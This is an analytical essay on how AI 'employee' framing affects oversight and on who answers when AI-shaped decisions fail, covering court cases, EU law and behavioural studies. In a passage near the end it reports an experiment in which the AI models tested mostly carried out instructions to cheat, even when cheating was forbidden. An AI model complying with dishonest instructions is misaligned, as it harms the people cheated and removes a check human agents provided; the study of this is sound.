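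The gap between 16% and 18% is minor and may come from different measures. In the March version, the F1 score fell by 16% in the subgroup, while the share of errors found fell by about 19%. It matters much more that BCG's summary doesn't say the result applies only to a subgroup. Across all managers, the share of errors found fell by about 1%, which is indistinguishable from no change. A bank with no AI on its chart would conclude from the summary that calling its software an employee makes staff miss nearly a fifth of the errors they would otherwise catch, but the experiment gives it no reason to expect that.

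In their summary for BCG's research institute, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues also write that they found "in a randomized experiment" that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust, but in the March version the evidence for this comes from the survey. Managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate were more worried about their jobs and had less trust in how their company would use AI, though they were also more optimistic about it. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers were 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when leaders described AI as people.

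Those companies chose their own language, and one that plans to replace staff may be more likely to talk about AI teammates. Its staff may be worried more by the plan than by the language. In the experiment, calling the AI an employee had no clear effect on how worried managers were about their jobs.

Kropp and colleagues also report that employee language doesn't make people much keener to adopt AI, although companies use it partly for that purpose. The experiment supports this finding, but about 90% of managers who were told about a tool already wanted to adopt AI, so the figure had little room to rise. The employee label did raise the share of managers who said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58% to 69% across the whole sample, but managers overall checked no less carefully.

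### Friends, thieves and copilots

Other studies of how people respond to descriptions of AI have mostly measured beliefs. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) had nearly 13,000 Americans complete the phrase "AI is like" between May 2023 and August 2024, then sorted the answers into 20 groups. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9% and an assistant at 8%. Some people compared AI to a fairy godmother, and about one in 200 compared it to a thief.

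People who compared AI to an assistant, a friend or a teacher tended to trust it more, but so did people who compared it to a library, which isn't human. Cheng and colleagues estimated how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound, and both qualities were associated with higher trust. Age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the impressions they conveyed raised this to 21%.

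Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to an "assistant", "friend" or "teacher", and less likely to compare it to a "computer" or "search engine". Metaphors that made AI sound human became 34% more common. The competence they implied fell by 8%, so people seem to have come to see AI as friendlier but not more capable. Companies were selling "copilots" and "companions" during these months, which may have contributed to the change. The friendly way chatbots talk may have contributed too, and the study doesn't show how much each did.

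Cheng and colleagues say their data can't show whether metaphors cause trust, because people who already trust AI may choose warmer ones. Metaphors can change opinions on some subjects. In older experiments they cite, people who read about crime as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment than people who read about it as a "beast". But people can use a warm metaphor for AI and still expect errors. One participant who compared AI to a personal assistant added that it is "not always perfect and can be prone to making mistakes".

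Two experiments found that people don't infer very much from such cues. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 270 American Reddit users read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. Half saw the assistant produce only a summary, while the other half also saw it produce topic tags and a fact-check. Some people in each group also saw a short explanation of why the assistant had produced its output.

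People who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, but did not clearly rate it as more intelligent, honest, able or well-meaning. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of these judgements. This is slight evidence against Bender and Hanna's argument that the credibility of one AI product spreads to others, since a better rating on one quality didn't clearly extend even to other qualities of the same assistant. But the test was weak, because people saw a small panel for a few minutes rather than years of headlines. Mao and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone verified the fact-check.

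*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups played a cooperation game. Some people read that one teammate was an AI, and others read that all were human. The label made little difference to how people cooperated, which depended mainly on what the rest of the group did. People with an AI teammate saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, and most said they wouldn't blame it for failures. The managers, by contrast, gave ALEX-3 over a quarter of the responsibility, perhaps because nobody in the game had worked for a company with AI on its organizational chart.

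Product names can have larger effects on belief. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, published a survey of about 2,000 drivers. The institute gave them the names of five driver-assistance systems but not their manufacturers. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, such as "Traffic Jam Assist". Those others included "Super Cruise", the only one of the five systems designed for hands-free driving.

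The drivers' beliefs didn't match what the systems could do. The name may not be the only cause, because many drivers would have heard of Tesla's Autopilot and its reputation. The survey also measured what people thought was safe, not what they did, and someone who thinks it's safe to let go of the wheel may still hold on.

### What people want to hand over

Many people are uneasy about AI however companies describe it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said AI in everyday life worried them more than it excited them, and most wanted more say in how it affects them. Executives seem more comfortable. Fortune (2026) reports that 76% of participants in a 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG study saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Yet in Wiles and colleagues' survey, only about a third of managers who had been told about a tool were comfortable with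 an AI agent on their organisation chart.

Workers want AI's help with some tasks but not others. O'Donnell describes a Stanford study in which researchers told 1,500 workers in 104 jobs what AI could do in their work and asked what would help. Law clerks wanted AI to help make sure all their cases were progressing. Sales representatives did not want an AI agent to check customers' credit ratings, although technology experts considered that task very suitable for AI. Workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human control than the experts thought necessary.

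The experts may be right about what AI can do, and the workers may still have good reasons. A sales representative who checks a customer's credit may learn something useful for the sale. Or she may just want to protect her job, and it is hard to tell these motives apart with a survey.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, extended the question to life outside work. They asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks, from booking travel to support during emotional distress. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than tasks that involved their health or their job. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less when they feared life would become less fulfilling.

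The researchers conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of a task while a person stays involved or has the final say, but their own count only partly supports this. They asked everyone who wanted some automation how the AI should perform the task, and sorted the answers into overlapping categories. People asked for help or collaboration in about 66% of answers, and for the AI to do the task itself in 48%. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or overrule in only 8.8% of answers, and asked for sources, reasons or confirmation that the AI had done something in 3.3%.

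Some people may have assumed they would approve a flight before the AI paid for it. People were also asked to imagine an AI that could do the whole task, which would make a check seem less necessary. But if most users don't think to ask for a check, a company that designs an agent around their requests could leave it out.

### From confidence to checking

A sales message might weaken checking indirectly, by making people more confident in the AI. There is evidence for separate steps in this process. Buteau summarises a study by Colaiacovo and Koning of 199 company founders. Founders who received optimistic information about AI rated its performance about 5 percentage points higher than those who received pessimistic information, and were about 4 points more willing to delegate work to AI alone.

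If those effects grew in proportion, a vendor who persuaded a buyer that software was right 80% of the time instead of 65% would make the buyer about 12 points more willing to delegate. This is a rough guess because beliefs about performance explained only a small part of the founders' decisions. Founders who agreed that AI matched people on about half of customer-service enquiries still disagreed sharply about whether to let it handle them alone.

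In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who used AI agents said their confidence in the AI affected how closely they checked its work, as did the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task. When they paid less attention, they skimmed summaries and approved commands without examining them, sometimes without noticing at the time. One person felt pressure to use AI because "others are using AI tools", which is the fear of missing out that Hanna describes. The interviews can't show whether a product's name or advertising influenced people, since they may not know themselves.

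Doubts about AI don't guarantee careful checking either. Confluence reports on a survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by Glean, a company that sells AI for the workplace. Those who used AI spent an average of 6.4 hours a week giving it background information and comparing, checking and correcting its answers, but 69% admitted to passing on AI work they couldn't stand behind, ranging from work they couldn't explain to work they believed was wrong. Glean benefits if employers think their current AI tools waste time, and the 69% combines minor lapses with serious ones. But people who knowingly pass on wrong answers already know the AI makes mistakes, so a more honest product description would do little to stop them.

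## Who answers when a decision shaped by AI goes wrong

Suppose the bank's software misreads a nurse's payslips and recommends refusing her loan. The loan officer signs the refusal, and the nurse loses the house she was about to buy. The software company says its product performs as described. The manager who bought it says he couldn't have predicted this error, and the officer says she had 2.4 minutes to decide. If all three have a fair excuse, nobody is responsible for the refusal. The bank could still dismiss the officer, but she would then take the blame for a decision she barely controlled. Measures to prevent either outcome can easily cause the other.

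### When nobody is fairly to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility. A person can fairly be held responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions in the light of them. The operator of an ordinary machine can predict its behaviour from the manual, so she accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault if the candle worked normally, but the manufacturer is at fault if it exploded.

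A machine that keeps learning after the sale doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake isn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody has enough control to be responsible for some of the harms they cause.

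He also considers having a human expert check every output and take responsibility for it. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. If every machine could have an expert to check it, he writes, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". This is too strong, since a draft can save an expert time even if she checks it, but his argument holds whenever checking the output properly takes as long as doing the work.

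The best reply to Matthias is that an organisation can be responsible for a system without controlling each output. The bank can't predict which applicants its software will misjudge, but it can test the software on old files, find that the software misjudges about 3% of them, and decide whether to use it. That decision meets both of his conditions, and the bank can name the person who makes it in advance. Employers already answer for most harm their staff cause at work, although they can't predict each mistake. Matthias leaves some room for this reply, since he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a lift without a proper warning.

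The reply works better for compensation than for blame. The bank can pay the nurse even if nobody there did anything wrong. If she wants someone to admit a fault, there may be none, because a manager who tested the software carefully and accepted a 3% error rate isn't guilty of misjudging her in particular. The reply also assumes that somebody tested the software and retests it when it changes.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

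A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb blame in the same way, but they protect the system's reputation at their own expense.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. News outlets blamed human error in their headlines. The operators did make things worse, but they acted on false information, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

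In 2009 an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood what was happening, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that under certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. An American rule also makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however little of the flight he controls by hand.

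The third case involves AI more directly. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and attention turned to the safety driver, who was seen on video looking down. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

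Elish chose these cases to explain a concept, so they can't show how often it applies. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the plaintiffs blamed its manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the malfunction, and investigators had already found the cause when the story became public. The people in her other cases deserved some blame. The Uber driver's only job, for example, was to watch the road. But Elish argues that they took much more blame than their share of control justified.

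A recent experiment suggests that outsiders do focus on the person they deal with. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a university timetable with a human adviser. Some advisers overlooked an invalid course, but every such mistake was corrected before the end, in some versions with the help of an AI assistant, so everyone got a valid timetable. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake but didn't trust the AI more for catching it. The adviser really had made the mistake, and the study measured trust, not blame, so this isn't a moral crumple zone. But it suggests that a patient or a borrower may go on judging the professional even when she can see that AI shaped the result. People inside an organisation may do the opposite, as in the accountability wedge, where managers gave part of the responsibility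 to an AI that can't face any consequences.

A rule that a person must sign every decision would nominally close what Matthias calls the "responsibility gap", since someone would always be answerable. But a signer with too little control over the decision to deserve that responsibility would be in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failures.

### What courts and clients have done

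In the best-known disputes so far, the organisation or professional who passed on the AI's output has had to answer for it. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already travelled. That was wrong, and another page of the website gave the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02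 with interest and fees.

The sum is small and the decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether a company can avoid liability with a clause that tells customers to check everything. But the tribunal's reasoning leaves little room for a responsibility gap. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, without asking whether anyone at the company could have predicted the chatbot's answer.

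*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in the Southern District of New York, concerned professionals who used AI themselves. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer in an injury suit against an airline, asked ChatGPT for earlier court decisions, and it invented several. Because Schwartz wasn't admitted to that court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked its style but read none of the decisions it cited and didn't ask Schwartz about his research. The airline's lawyers soon reported that they couldn't find the cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca defended them for more than two months. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that the court imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

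The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but said lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" and must make sure their filings are accurate. Like the loan officer in set-up (c), LoDuca had formal but not real authority over the document, though he had chosen that position. He had weeks to read the cases and could have refused to sign. Schwartz had looked for one of the cases and failed to find it. Neither man was a moral crumple zone, because both could easily have prevented the error.

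Many others have made the same mistake. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of them involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Penalties for lawyers can be heavier than in *Mata*. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a Californian lawyer from a case over made-up citations and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

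New cases are now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when Robert's article appeared, less than eight weeks into it. He mostly credits better AI. Fear of penalties may have helped too, and judges may have stopped writing about such a familiar mistake. The database includes only the cases Charlotin has found in which a court dealt with invented material, so it doesn't count filings where nobody noticed it.

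AI can invent fewer cases, as it already does, and still make as many errors overall. Hicks describes tests in which the strongest AI models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments, or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. A lawyer can find an invented case by looking it up, but has to know the client's case well to notice a missing argument. Lawyers who check only that the cited cases exist will miss these other errors.

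### A refund for a report

The consulting firm Deloitte answered to a client instead of a court. In December 2024 the Australian government hired it for A$439,000 to review an IT system that, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025), automates penalties for jobseekers. An academic found that Deloitte's report cited works that don't exist, and Paoli (2025) adds that it included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

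Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) released show that it had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte had also used AI to summarise a legal case and complete citations but had not told the department, although Deloitte's own policy required it to. The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, a little over a fifth of the contract's value. Deloitte corrected the report but stood by its findings.

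Deloitte's chief executive later apologised and took responsibility for the failure to follow "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025). The firm answered publicly, so no junior consultant had to. But an outsider caught the errors, not the firm or the department that had paid for independent assurance. One cited article argued against the kind of strict welfare conditions that the system enforces, which a reader relying on the citation would not have known.

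In all three disputes, the AI's mistake was easy to prove once somebody looked, for example by checking whether a court case existed. But the nurse might never learn that the software had misread her payslips, and even if she did, the bank could say that the officer had considered her file. Laws that require a person to be involved are meant partly for people in her position.

### When a score is the decision

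Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out the three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan clearly meets the third condition, but a bank could try to avoid the second by having an officer sign the refusal.

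In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a related way around the law. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only produced the score and the lender made the decision, but the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. As quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court found that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as only a preparatory step would risk letting companies get round Article 22. The CJEU described such scoring as prohibited in principle, but a company may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract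 or consent, it must let the person contest the decision before a human.

The ruling is based on who has real authority over a decision, not who has it formally. If the officer in (c) worked from an outside agency's score and refused nearly everyone below the cut-off, the score would still count as the decision, even though she signed the refusals. The court didn't rule on software that a bank runs itself, but guidance from European data protection authorities supports the same approach. Under that guidance, a person's involvement counts only if she has the authority and competence to change the result.

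The share of low scores that end in refusal is an imperfect test, though, because a careful officer whose software is usually right will also agree with it nearly every time. A regulator would have to find out what she does with the files the software gets wrong.

The EU's AI Act goes further by trying to make the human check work. It classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with exceptions such as fraud detection. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article explicitly lists automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. Organisations using these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed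 them, and for systems such as credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027.

### Can a rule make oversight work?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that rules requiring human oversight can do what they promise. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. Because the policies assume that people can, governments can justify using faulty or controversial algorithms by saying that a human is watching. The human check then makes the system look safer than it is, and the overseer takes the blame when it fails.

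The experiments on wrong advice and on human checks mostly support his first objection. Knowing about automation bias may not be enough either, since the trained doctors in the Pakistani trial still scored lower when the AI's advice contained errors.

Green's second objection is harder to test, since nobody knows which systems governments would have dropped if they couldn't promise oversight. It also applies to some kinds of human involvement more than others. An officer who hears appeals may be no better than the software at predicting repayment, but she can learn that the gap in the nurse's employment was parental leave, information the software didn't have.

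He would require agencies to justify why an algorithm is appropriate before using it, and to show evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public could then review the plan. A bank could meet a similar standard by planting errors in its officers' files and publishing how many the officers caught. If officers reviewing 200 files a day caught one planted error in ten, the bank could hardly claim to a regulator that they were overseeing the software.

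### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

The threat of a lawsuit also shapes how professionals treat AI advice. In 2021, Kevin Tobia and two colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had chosen a drug dose with the help of AI. The patient was harmed in every version, but the versions differed in whether the AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor followed it. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard dose didn't protect her in the same way.

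In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI. About 73% did when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had missed the bleed too, about 50% did, which is not clearly different from the result without AI. Jurors were more lenient towards the radiologist who had overruled the AI if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

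The jurors read short written stories, and they didn't deliberate or hear an expert witness. Every story ended badly for the patient, so the jurors never saw the many times when a doctor was right to overrule the software. Still, these results give a doctor a reason to agree with the AI whenever she is unsure, because if it turns out to be wrong, she will at least not be the only one who missed the problem.

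### When ignoring AI becomes negligent

More accurate AI strengthens that reason. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and American courts sometimes describe the test with a formula from a 1947 case. Someone is careless if she skips a precaution for which

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. This has the same form as the test for when checking AI output pays for itself, except that it counts harm to everyone. Suppose that consulting AI would cut a doctor's rate of serious missed diagnoses from three in 1,000 patients to two, and that each one causes $500,000 of harm. Consulting it is then worth $500 per patient. If it costs $20 of her time, a doctor who doesn't bother is careless by this test.

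She couldn't necessarily defend herself by saying that her colleagues don't use it either. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In medicine, courts usually give more weight to normal practice, so consulting AI may become a legal duty for doctors only once many of them do it.

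A doctor who is required to consult an AI may still be free to overrule it, but doing so becomes harder to defend as the AI becomes more accurate. If a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time and the AI 95%, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in 77% of their disagreements. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99%, it is right in about 95% of them. A doctor who overrules it without any further information will then nearly always be wrong, and a patient's lawyer can say so in court. If she protects herself by accepting every answer, she no longer acts as a check on the AI, though the decision is still recorded in her name.

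Courts could avoid this by asking what reason the doctor had. A doctor who heard an abnormal heart sound that wasn't in the notes has information the AI lacked. The 95% figure also doesn't measure what the 84-year-old woman wants. If she understands the risk of a stroke and still refuses the blood thinner because she is more afraid of a bleed that would make her lose her home, her doctor isn't negligent for respecting that choice, however good the AI's predictions are. Parsons and Rodman want someone to answer for such departures from the guideline, and a doctor who records her reasons at the time can do so.

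### Asking for a result without asking how

Responsibility also affects what people do before anything goes wrong, because they behave worse when they can distance themselves from a misdeed. In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 experiments in *Nature* on dishonesty and delegation to AI. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting them. When they only had to set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

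Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "report a six when it's a two". Köbis and colleagues think this vagueness makes cheating easier on the conscience. The stakes were small and a die roll has no obvious victim, so people may cheat less when they can see somebody getting hurt. But managers often set goals in the same way. A manager who tells an AI agent to "reduce losses on small loans" may, without asking for it, get a system that turns away people it should have accepted.

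The researchers also had people and AI models carry out other people's instructions. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the human agents often refused, even though complying would have earned them more. The AI models they tested mostly complied. Explicitly forbidding cheating in the instructions made the models cheat less, but didn't reliably stop them. Newer models may refuse more often. If they don't, a company that replaces its staff with AI agents loses people who might have refused to cheat or spotted a mistake.

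### What makes responsibility real

Matthias starts from two conditions, knowledge and control. In practice, they mean that a person who is to answer for a decision needs information about the case, time to use it, and the power to refuse. The people who took the blame in these cases, or would take it, had very different amounts of each.

| Person | Information | Time | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
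| Operators at Three Mile Island | Instruments that misled them | Little, amid many alarms | Limited |
| Lawyer who signed in *Mata* | Could look up every case | Weeks | Full |
| Loan officer in (c) | A bare recommendation | 2.4 minutes | Formal, but she has 200 files to get through |

The lawyer had everything he needed and didn't use it, so blaming him was fair. The officer's position is much more like that of the plant operators. To put her in the lawyer's position, the bank would have to show her what the recommendation is based on and how uncertain it is. If she needs 15 minutes for each file, she can review 32 a day, and the bank would need six or seven officers for the work she does now. The bank would also have to let her send files back without penalty. Officers aren't free to refuse in practice if doing so makes them miss their targets and lose their bonuses.

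The bank also needs a named owner for the system as a whole, because the officers didn't choose the software, set its cut-off or decide how many files they would each get. The owner should be the manager who can change those things and switch the software off. The experiment with ALEX-3 suggested that naming someone may not be enough, so the bank should also tell him in advance the highest error rate it will accept and what will happen to him if the system exceeds it.

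Under that arrangement, the bank compensates the nurse, and the manager has to explain why the software misread her payslips and why nobody noticed. The officer answers for the mistake only if she had the time and evidence to see it and signed anyway. If the bank can't give the officer that time, it can say openly that the software decides, put the manager's name on the refusal letter, and tell the nurse how to reach someone who can change the decision.
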